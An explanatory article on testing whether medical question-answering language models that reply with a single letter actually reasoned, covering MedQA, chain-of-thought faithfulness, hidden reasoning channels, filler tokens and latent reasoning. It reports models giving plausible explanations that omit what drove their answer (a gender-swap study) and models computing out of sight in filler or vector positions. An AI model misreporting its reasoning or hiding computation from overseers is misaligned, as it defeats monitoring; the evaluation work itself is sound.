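# Evaluating medical question-answering models that give an answer without visible reasoning

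## Clinical exam questions, one-letter answers and what counts as faithful reasoning

Medical question answering is the task of correctly answering questions about disease, diagnosis or treatment. Researchers use it to measure how much medicine a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) can handle. Most of the standard tests are multiple choice, and some models reply with a single letter. This kind of reply, a terse answer, includes no reasoning steps. It is easy to mark, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the model worked from the patient's findings to a diagnosis and then to the answer, or reached the right letter some other way. Evaluators have to investigate this indirectly, and how much they can establish depends on the questions, on how the model turns a question into a letter, and on how much of the model they can inspect.

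### MedQA

The best-known test of this kind is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from real and mock medical board exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan that were free to read online. The US part has 12,723 questions. Published "MedQA scores" usually refer to the 1,273 in its test set.

The US questions circulate in four-option and five-option forms. To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four, but one of the two sample questions in their paper has options A to E. An evaluator should record which form a score comes from, because random guessing would average 25% on four options and 20% on five.

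Some items ask for a single fact, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia. Others are vignettes, which describe a patient and then ask for the diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test or the mechanism at work. Jin and colleagues counted 98 vignettes in a sample of 100 US questions, but vignettes made up only 25% of their sample from mainland China and 31% of their sample from Taiwan. A vignette that asks for the diagnosis may need only one inference from the findings, while one that asks for a treatment or a mechanism requires the reader to infer the diagnosis first and then use it. One sample question describes a 57-year-old man with a wasted, weak right arm and a stiff right leg, and the correct option is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. The link between the two is the nerve disease ALS. It is an intermediate concept, meaning a fact that is absent from the question but needed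 to connect its findings to the answer.

The vignette format does not guarantee that a question needs much reasoning, because a long patient history can contain one phrase that gives the answer away. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier, trained on expert labels, that sorts questions into reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy. It classified only 32.8% of questions across a range of biomedical benchmarks as reasoning-heavy. This figure is a rough guide, since it covers more than MedQA and the classifier was right on 81% of held-out questions.

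### The cisplatin question

*When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) discusses a MedQA item about a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who has had ringing in his ear for two days. He received his first course of chemotherapy a week ago, and a hearing test shows a 45-decibel sensorineural loss, meaning the fault is in the inner ear or the nerve. The question is how the drug that caused these symptoms works against the tumour. The correct option is D, that it cross-links DNA.

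The question does not name the drug. A clinician would infer the intermediate concept, cisplatin, from hearing damage after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and then recall that cisplatin kills cells by cross-linking their DNA.

Basu and Chakraborty gave the item to several models and told them to think step by step. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, from the ear damage to cisplatin to its effect on DNA. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two steps, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote only "D". All three answers were correct. GPT-OSS-120B wrote fewer than two reasoning steps on 62% of 500 MedQA questions, although it wrote out its steps for nearly all questions about the sentiment of film reviews.

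Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this brevity may accurately reflect that the model has no need to reason about medical questions. A one-letter answer is not enough evidence for that, because GPT-OSS-120B could have produced the same letter in different ways. It may have generated hidden reasoning (text that the evaluator did not see), used something like "cisplatin" as an intermediate step in its internal computation without writing the word, or linked "bladder" and "chemotherapy" directly to "DNA".

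### How accurate the models are

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the US test questions right. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested models on all 1,273 questions for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), and GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 96.86%. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has archived its *MedQA* (2026) leaderboard and stopped testing new models on MedQA because scores had saturated. In the final table, from April 2026, fifteen models are within two points of the leader.

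Models have not improved equally on all medical tests. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that even a small model (9 billion parameters) now beats GPT-4's 2023 score on MedQA, but that the best 2026 score on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, is 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2%.

Most of the top MedQA scores belong to models that can reason before they answer. Freyer and colleagues asked every general-purpose model for a final reply containing only a letter, but most were free to generate reasoning first. The loss in accuracy without that reasoning varies a lot between models. In their tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 94.50% in its normal mode and 85.00% with reasoning switched off. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) found a much smaller loss for GPT-6 Sol, from 82.7% to 80.7% on MetaMedQA, a variant of MedQA that includes unanswerable questions. So at least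 some models answer most exam questions correctly without written reasoning.

Decision models, a new class of product, are designed to return a probability for each option and generate no text. The best of the thirteen that Freyer and colleagues tested reached 89.08% on MedQA. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) compared two decision models with the text-generating models they derive from. The decision models trailed by 3 and 5 percentage points over 32 tasks, but by 11 and 15 on five tasks that call for clinical judgement, such as assigning urgency in an emergency department. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of intermediate steps for combining several findings.

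That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. On a set of hard diagnostic cases, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that the decision model Jev scored 59.8%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% with its reasoning switched off. Neither model wrote any reasoning, so something other than written reasoning accounts for most of that gap.

### How a model produces one letter

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the question into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a new list, called a hidden state or activation, from the lists at that position and earlier ones. The list at "chemotherapy" can therefore carry information about "bladder", which appears earlier in the text. Even a small model such as Qwen3-0.6B, which Basu and Chakraborty also examined, has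 28 layers.

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only the four answer letters matter and their logits are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 6 for D. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 403.4, which add up to 433.6. D therefore gets a probability of 403.4/433.6, or 93%, and A gets about 5%. The software then outputs the most probable token or, in some settings, draws one at random according to the probabilities.

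One such run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To generate a longer reply, the software adds each new token to the input and runs the model again.

A chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, changes how the model can compute that answer. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of reasoning in medical models, describes chain of thought as breaking a problem into a sequence of intermediate steps. Once GPT-5.4 has written "cisplatin", that word is part of the input to every later forward pass, and the final letter can depend on it. A model that outputs "D" straight away has to connect the ringing ears to DNA in its hidden states, within the layers of a single pass.

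A written chain of reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, though, because the answer may not depend on it. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted GPT-5.4's five steps one at a time and asked again, the answer was still D each time.

### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Accuracy measures only the answers, as the share that match the key. For explanations, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out, it can convince people even when the model's answer is wrong.

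In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations read well but never mentioned gender, which drove the choice. On medical questions, the researchers also found explanations in which the model misreported which pieces of evidence had influenced its answer.

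Jacovi and Goldberg draw some practical rules from the distinction. Human judges should not rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already understood the model's process would not need an explanation. Whether the answer is correct should not affect the rating, since a wrong answer also comes from a process. Faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies the computation, and a strict test will always find a case where they differ. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the process directly, and that the available proxy measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

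The term "faithful" is awkward to apply to one-letter answers. "D" can be accurate, but it contains no explanation that could be plausible or faithful. Instead, the evaluator supplies the explanation to be tested, for example "the model answered D because it inferred cisplatin". That explanation is still faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer, whether or not a good doctor would have reasoned that way.

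A model can reach the right letter by a shortcut that would fail on another patient. A shortcut is a route to the answer that bypasses the inference the question is meant to test. Suppose the model simply associated chemotherapy for bladder cancer with DNA cross-linking. It would get this patient right. Suppose a second patient with the same cancer is on a common four-drug regimen that includes both cisplatin and doxorubicin. His hearing is fine, but his heart begins to fail. The likely cause is doxorubicin, which acts mainly by blocking an enzyme that cells need to untangle their DNA. The shortcut would still produce "cross-links DNA", which is now wrong. On the exam, the shortcut and the proper inference earn the same mark. Sim and Chen say more generally that accuracy scores give little insight into how medical models reach their answers, and they argue that clinicians need that insight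 to resolve cases where the model and the expert disagree.

### Three levels of access

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on what the model's provider makes available.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The reply, often with a count of the tokens used | Looking for signs of hidden reasoning; deleting or reordering steps, if there are any; asking for an explanation; changing the findings, the options or the wording |
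| Text with probabilities | The above, plus a probability for each answer letter | The above, plus measuring shifts that are too small to change the letter |
| Full weights | The above, plus every hidden state | The above, plus reading and altering the hidden states |

Matton and colleagues assumed only text access to the model. They edited the questions, collected repeated replies and used these to estimate how often each answer came up. This approach takes many more queries, and small effects are easy to miss.

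Probabilities remove some of that drawback, but providers do not always supply them in full. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested them for GPT-6 Sol's output tokens and got incomplete data. For their main analysis, they used percentages that the model wrote in its reply. Those percentages are generated text and may not match the softmax probabilities.

With a model's full weights, an evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a chosen piece of information (such as "cisplatin") in the hidden states. The evaluator can also use the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into token scores as if that layer were the last. In activation patching, the evaluator replaces a hidden state in one run with the one from another run to see whether the answer changes.

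All of these tests need an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. At least three of Basu and Chakraborty's ten main models are open-weight, although their paper says none are. Freyer and colleagues list GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 as open-weight, and OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS-120B in 2025. Researchers can therefore run every test in the table on the model that answered the cisplatin question with only "D", but not on GPT-5.4, which wrote five steps.

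Having a model's weights helps only if the evaluator runs the model, and a local copy may not behave exactly like the hosted service a hospital uses. Yang and colleagues compared local and hosted versions of the decision model Clef. The two gave the same answer 99.7% of the time on findings from chest X-ray reports and 97.2% of the time on questions about medical images.

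## Finding out whether the model reasoned out of sight

Four different processes can lead a model to output only "D", and they require different tests. If the model wrote reasoning that the evaluator never received, the evaluator's first task is to obtain it. If the model wrote no reasoning, the evaluator has only the question, the answer probabilities and the hidden states to work with.

| Process | What happens between the question and the letter | Where it leaves a trace |
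|---|---|---|
| Single forward pass | The model computes the letter directly from the question | Hidden states only |
| Hidden reasoning | The model writes reasoning text, which the provider or the evaluator's own software leaves out | Token counts, a separate field in the reply, response time |
| Filler tokens | Dots, numbers or other meaningless tokens stand before the answer, and the model computes at those positions | The filler is visible, but its content is only in the hidden states |
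| Latent reasoning | A specially built model passes itself lists of numbers in place of words | The model's design and its hidden states |

Hidden reasoning is the first possibility to rule out, because most of the top scorers on MedQA can reason before they answer. Finding it doesn't prove that it affected the answer, since a model may write a long hidden text and still choose the option it would have chosen without it.

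### The checks, cheapest first

An evaluator can start with the token counts, which most providers report for each request. Some list reasoning tokens separately. For *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025), researchers told GPT-5 to return a letter and a one-sentence justification, with no step-by-step working. They also logged the reasoning tokens that the model generated before each reply, which did not appear in the replies themselves. Where a provider gives only the total output tokens, the evaluator can subtract the tokens in the visible reply. A letter and its formatting take only a few tokens, so a total of 300 means that nearly all of the output was not in the visible reply.

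The next step is to check the whole reply, not just its main text. Providers that return reasoning usually put it in a separate field, but the field's name varies. W&B's *View reasoning information* calls it "reasoning_content". OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight GPT-OSS models to call it "reasoning", in a guide available in Chinese translation as *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*. A script that checks for only one of these names will miss reasoning returned under the other, without any error message.

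An empty reasoning field doesn't prove that the model didn't reason. Cerebras, another company that hosts models, offers a "hidden" format for GPT-OSS-120B. According to its documentation for a different model, this format omits the reasoning from the response, but the model still generates it and the tokens still count. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported getting no reasoning field from GPT-OSS-120B even after setting a reasoning effort. Outsiders may get only the token count from OpenAI's commercial models. According to *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post by Mozilla.ai, OpenAI does not return the reasoning text through its Completion API, a common interface for developers.

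Many reasoning models have an effort setting, and evaluators can run the same questions at each level to see whether the number of unseen tokens grows. The setting alone doesn't reliably show whether the model reasoned before a particular answer. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of the reasoning behind socially biased answers, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of those answers had no reasoning text, while others had some.

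Response time is a weaker clue than token counts and is useful mainly when those counts are unavailable. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 2,000 hidden tokens add a noticeable 20 seconds, but 24 tokens add only about a quarter of a second, which ordinary network delay can hide. A busy server also answers slowly, so the evaluator should repeat each question many times.

If the model is open-weight, an evaluator can learn much more by running it locally. The August 2026 blog post *what is reasoning* shows raw output from a GPT-OSS model, in which the reasoning is ordinary text between special markers. A program called a parser diverts this text into a separate stream, so an evaluator who saves the output before parsing sees every token the model generated. This establishes what the model does under the local settings, but a hosted service may have used others.

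The last check makes the model give the letter first. The evaluator writes the start of the model's reply, up to where the letter belongs, and lets the model generate only the next token. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, similarly suppressed Kimi K2.5's reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the evaluator would open the final message immediately.

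If the forced letters match the originals on nearly every question, the model can answer this exam without written reasoning, although it may still have used some in the original run. If accuracy falls, the original answers probably depended on generated text. Kimi K2.5 lost 9.5 percentage points on MedQA when Freyer and colleagues switched its reasoning off, so its answers changed from right to wrong on at least 9.5% of the questions. Part of such a drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since a reasoning model has learned to write its reasoning first.

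### GPT-OSS-120B and its one-letter answers

Without these checks, researchers may misinterpret a short answer. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, answered the cisplatin question with only "D". The first version of Basu and Chakraborty's paper suggested that the model might not need to reason about medicine. The revision, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), suggests that such short answers may be the strongest sign of shortcutting. Both interpretations assume that the model did no reasoning beyond the text that Basu and Chakraborty collected.

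OpenAI's documentation gives good reason to doubt this. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to reason in a chain of thought, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) much as it did for its reasoning model o3. The model writes its chain of thought in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a separate "final" channel. OpenAI also advises developers not to show users the raw chain of thought without filtering or summarising it. Software that keeps only the final channel will display a bare "D" whether or not the model reasoned in the analysis channel.

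The wording of the prompts may explain why the model left out visible steps so often on medical questions and so rarely on film reviews. For the reviews, Basu and Chakraborty told the model to think through word choice, tone and context, then conclude. Their MedQA prompt asked for a step-by-step answer but added "Final answer: single letter A/B/C/D." A model with separate analysis and final channels could follow that instruction by reasoning in the analysis channel and putting only the letter in the final one. When GPT-OSS-120B did write visible steps on MedQA, it averaged 9.8 per example in the revised paper, which would be odd if it could answer these questions without reasoning.

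*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, also points towards hidden reasoning. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-OSS-120B used nearly as few at its default medium effort. Even a fraction of that is far more than a one-letter answer needs, although the figures cover many tasks besides MedQA. Raising the effort improved the GPT-OSS models' scores on almost every dataset, so the extra text does seem to help with medical tasks.

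Another result in the revised paper is hard to reconcile with a model that needs no reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty compared step-by-step prompts with prompts that asked for the answer directly, using 100 questions for each model and task. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on MedQA by 76 percentage points. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the direct answers were right at most 24% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the step-by-step score was near the 90.6% that *From Small to Large* reports for this model, the direct score was about 15%.

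This conflicts with the idea that the bare letters came from a single pass. If they did, and nine in ten were correct, the model could answer about 56% of all the questions correctly without reasoning (0.62 × 0.9). A direct prompt should then have scored at least that much, but it scored less than half that.

The most likely explanation for such a low score is a measurement fault. Kimi K2.5 shows the same problem more clearly. With direct prompts, it scored 0% on film reviews whose only possible labels are positive and negative, although guessing would get about half of them right. The same model got 85% of MedQA right with its reasoning switched off. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model cannot produce correct answers without its steps, but a score of zero is more typical of software that finds no answer to mark. This could happen if a low limit on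 output tokens cut the model off while it was still reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty had already caught a similar error. Their software first scored Claude Opus at 27% on sorting news articles by topic because it counted incidental uses of the word "world" as the model's answer. After they corrected the error, the score was 86%.

A token limit could account for both of GPT-OSS-120B's results. With enough tokens, the model would reason in the analysis channel and then give a correct letter, and with too few it would never reach the letter. This is a conjecture. Some or all of the bare letters could instead be true single-pass answers, which the *BiasTrace* figures show to be common at low effort. The host could also have dropped reasoning that Basu and Chakraborty's software would otherwise have kept.

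Anyone with the right hardware could find out, because the model is open-weight. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) inspected its activations in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, and OpenAI says it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. An evaluator could rerun the 500 questions with the same prompt at each effort level and count how many of the single-letter answers came with text in the analysis channel. Basu and Chakraborty kept all their raw responses, so if these include token counts, no rerun is needed.

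Whether the model reasoned out of sight also affects their broader argument. They class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model and argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning is what makes written steps matter. But OpenAI says GPT-OSS-120B also had that training.

### What a model can work out without words

A model can plausibly have answered in a single pass only if one pass is enough for the question. OpenAI's own scores for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that this depends on the task. Switching from high to low reasoning effort reduced its accuracy from 90.0% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 95.8% to 56.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Low effort still allows some reasoning, so these figures understate how much accuracy would fall with none.

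Brauer and colleagues had two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer short problems immediately, with no written reasoning. For example, to give the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India, the model has to retrieve "Chandigarh", which isn't in the question, much as "cisplatin" isn't in the bladder cancer question. DeepSeek V3 got 61% of such questions right and Kimi K2 got 69%. Both did far worse when they had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

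The researchers then put meaningless filler between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Accuracy rose on every task:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
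| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Dots contain no information, but the model computes a hidden state at every layer for each dot and can use those states when it produces the answer. Brauer and colleagues examined these states with the logit lens. When a model added two facts correctly, the first fact tended to appear at the earliest filler positions, the second further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. For the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, these would be 74, 6 and 80. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

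To test whether the answer depended on these states, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the recalled fact and copied the stored values at the filler positions from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the values came from rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore partly determine the answer.

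Brauer and colleagues also tried to read the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions and had another language model guess what the first was working on. It identified the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of correctly answered examples. Part of this success came from context. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, the guessing model still named the correct pair 39% of the time for DeepSeek V3, presumably because the list also contained names of elements. In medicine, a guessing model given a list with "bladder" and "hearing" could easily infer "cisplatin" even if the model under test never represented the drug.

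An evaluator can see filler but may not think to look for it. When given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts, and this raised its accuracy on the equations. Filler before the question did not help. In a MedQA prompt, the answer options and formatting instructions usually come after the patient's history, so they may give the model similar extra room to compute even when it outputs only one token. Brauer and colleagues did not test this, and none of their tasks were medical.

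Models' ability to reason without writing seems to have grown quickly. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and found no benefit. They also cite recent measurements by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability rises closely with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. A correct one-letter answer to a question that needs two or three inferences is therefore weaker evidence of hidden text than it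 would have been a few years ago.

### Models built to reason without words

Some developers replace written reasoning on purpose. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedSynapse-V*, describe a model for questions about medical images such as X-rays and tissue slides. It works on a sequence of this form:

[image; question; m₁, …, m_N; answer]

Each m is a list of numbers as long as one of the model's hidden states. The model can attend to it from later positions as it would to a token, but it doesn't correspond to any word. Zhu and colleagues call these lists implicit diagnostic memories, and they report that a model using them diagnoses more accurately than models that write out a chain of thought.

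In the first stage of training, a separate network that can outline organs and lesions supplies the information for the lists. In the last stage, a small module learns to produce similar lists from the model's own reading of the image and question, and the separate network is no longer needed. Between these stages, Zhu and colleagues deal with the risk that the model ignores the lists and goes straight from the image to an answer. They blank out the part of the image information that matters for the diagnosis, compute a new set of lists M′, and reward the model according to how much its output depended on the original set M:

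r = Σ_t log [ p(o_t | M) / p(o_t | M′) ]

Here o_t is the output token at position t, and both probabilities are also conditioned on the image, the question and the earlier output. Suppose the output is the single token "B", with a probability of 0.8 under M and 0.4 under M′. The reward is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the lists didn't change the probability, the reward would be zero.

An evaluator with access to the weights and the separate network could compute the same quantity for a finished model. A positive value would mean that the answer depends on the information in the lists about that region of the image. The evaluator could not tell from this value whether the lists represent a diagnosis or some incidental feature of the image.

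The simpler checks would miss this kind of reasoning. The lists are not text, so they would not appear in a reasoning field or a count of generated words. Zhu and colleagues report that the lists add almost no computation, so response time would look normal too. The evaluator has to learn about the lists from the model's published design or its code or, for a closed model, from the provider.

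## How step-level tests work and why they fail on one-letter answers

Once an evaluator has all of a model's written reasoning, step-level tests can check whether the answer depended on it. These tests remove, isolate, alter or reorder the written steps and check whether the answer changes. They cannot run on a reply that contains only "D". Even on longer replies, a low score can have several causes.

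### Removing, isolating and shuffling steps

Basu and Chakraborty first ask a model to think step by step, and they record its answer. Their software splits the reply into sentences at the punctuation, discards sentences shorter than 15 characters and treats each remaining sentence as a step. It drops any reply with fewer than two steps. For a reply with n steps, they then ask the question again 2n + 3 times:

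- In n trials, they remove one step and show the rest. If the answer changes, the step was necessary.
- In n trials, they show one step alone. If the model gives its original answer, the step was sufficient.
- In three trials, they show all the steps in random order and check whether the answer changes.

A reply with six steps therefore takes 15 trials. Testing one model on one task costs about $1 to $2.

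Necessity is the number of necessary steps divided by n, and sufficiency is the number of sufficient steps divided by n. In the revised version of their paper, Basu and Chakraborty combine the two into a score they call SLRC:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score is 1 if every step is necessary and no step is sufficient on its own. It is 0 if no step is necessary or if every step is sufficient on its own. In the paper's six-step example, two steps are necessary and one is sufficient on its own, so the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or 0.28.

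These numbers are less informative for very short chains. If there are only two steps, removing one leaves the other alone, so the necessity and sufficiency trials are nearly the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two steps on the cisplatin question, so once the necessity trials had shown that neither was necessary, the sufficiency trials could add little.

A reply of "D" has no steps, so n is zero and necessity and sufficiency are both 0/0, which is undefined, not zero. A script that fills in missing values with zeros would give "D" the same necessity as an eleven-step explanation in which no step mattered. Basu and Chakraborty avoid this error by dropping such replies, but their results then describe only the questions on which the model wrote steps.

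### The MedQA results and the missing questions

| Model | Questions tested | Average steps | Necessity | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 486 | 5.8 | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 493 | 7.3 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 500 | 17.1 | 4.0% | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 192 | 9.8 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 94.3% |

Removing a step changed GPT-5.4's answer in only about 4 of roughly 3,600 cases. Basu and Chakraborty call steps like these decorative, meaning the model would have reached the same answer without them. In the revised paper, they also report 24% necessity for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which is far above the other four models but below the 30% they require for high necessity.

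The first three models wrote usable steps on nearly all of the 500 questions. GPT-OSS-120B did so on only 192, so its 1.2% necessity rate leaves out the other 308. If it had written steps on those too, its necessity rate over all 500 questions could have been anywhere from about 0.5% (192 × 1.2% ÷ 500), if none of the added steps were necessary, to about 62%, if all of them were. The step-level results cannot narrow this range.

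The 192 questions are also a poor sample of the rest. The model did not answer them with a bare letter, perhaps because they were harder or because their wording prompted an explanation, so what an evaluator learns from them may not apply to the questions it did answer that way.

The revised paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of GPT-OSS-120B's MedQA replies with enough steps to be usable, 38% in one place and 52% in another. With 52%, the possible range would still run from about 0.6% to 49%.

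### Redacting the evidence that a step cites

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed ways of scoring clinical reasoning and identified only one clinical study that removes steps to see whether they matter. That study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model returned an answer and up to five steps, each of which had to include a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "[REDACTED]" and asked for a new answer.

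Redaction removes evidence from the question, although the paper describes it as removing reasoning steps. The model does not see its earlier reasons in the second run. On average, redaction changed the answer for 10% of ChatGPT-5's steps, 12% of Claude's and 11% of Gemini's.

One of their examples shows why the rate might be low even for a model that uses the evidence. The question asks for the diagnosis of a six-month-old boy with silver hair and recurrent bacterial infections. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so the model still had that information.

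Redacting steps harmed ChatGPT-5's predictions slightly more often than it improved them, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude that redaction helped more often than it harmed. Redaction turned 5% of the model's right answers wrong and 31% of its wrong answers right. But the model had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so on average it lost about 4.6 questions and gained about 2.5, which agrees with the drop in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same arithmetic gives Claude a net loss of about 7.5 questions, which fits the 8-point drop in the paper's results table better than the 1-point drop in its text.

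The experiment is weak evidence that the models' explanations were unfaithful, but its design is useful. An evaluator can choose which words to redact from a question without the model's help, so the same edit works when the model answers with one letter.

### What other step-level methods need

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a method called early answering. They asked the model to answer with none of its chain of thought, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the model gives its final answer early and never changes it, the later sentences probably had no influence. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

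Early answering is the only one of these methods that can still be run when there are no steps, because it can ask the model for a direct answer. But a bare "D" is already a direct answer, so the test answer and the original reply match automatically and the evaluator learns nothing.

The evaluator can learn more from a direct answer by also having the model write a chain of reasoning for the same question. If the two answers differ repeatedly, writing steps can change what this model answers. The evaluator should compare answers question by question, since the overall score can stay nearly the same when individual answers change. Among the eight tasks Lanham and colleagues tested, the chain had its second-largest influence on answers in a set of logic problems, yet it raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

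They also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In another test, they reworded the chain of thought. Neither test can be run unless the model writes at least one sentence of reasoning.

Some methods can detect influence that is too small to change the letter. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replace one step with a wrong version, delete everything after it and measure the margin between the logit of the right answer and that of its strongest rival. They scale the margins so that different models are comparable, and then compute:

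decay = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the decay is 75, so the step mattered even though the right answer is still ahead. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident. One Gemma model got 99% of a set of logic problems right with an average decay of −52.5. The method needs a written step and access to the logits. When a model gives only a letter, the evaluator can measure the clean margin but has no step to corrupt.

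Another approach changes the model itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the content of one written step, then ask for a direct answer with no chain in the prompt. If the answer changes and the model keeps its other abilities, they count the step as faithful. The step's text determines what the model is trained to forget, and they check whether the forgetting worked by measuring how much the probability of that text drops.

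A one-letter reply supplies no such text, but an evaluator could write it. With an open-weight model, the evaluator could try to train the model to forget that "cisplatin causes hearing loss" and check whether it still answers "D". A different answer would suggest that the original relied on that knowledge, provided the training had not damaged related knowledge too. Tutek and colleagues did not test this variant.

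Newer scores have the same problem as necessity. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines unfaithfulness as D₁/(D₁ + D₂). D₁ measures how much the model's predictions depend on earlier steps that do not logically support what follows, and D₂ how much they depend on earlier steps that do. With no steps, both are zero and the score is again 0/0.

### What low necessity can mean

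Basu and Chakraborty leave the full question in the prompt during every trial, even when they tell the model to rely only on a single step. A model that can answer from the question alone will give the same letter whatever steps it sees. It will have zero necessity and 100% sufficiency, and an irrelevant sentence would pass the sufficiency test too. This must happen often, since some models answer more than 80% of these questions correctly without written reasoning.

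Low necessity therefore shows that the model could do without a given sentence when it answered again, not whether it used the sentence the first time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the stricter view that a step is more trivial the more freely one can change it without affecting the conclusion. This fairly describes how much the sentence adds to the prompt, but it does not show how the model first reached the answer.

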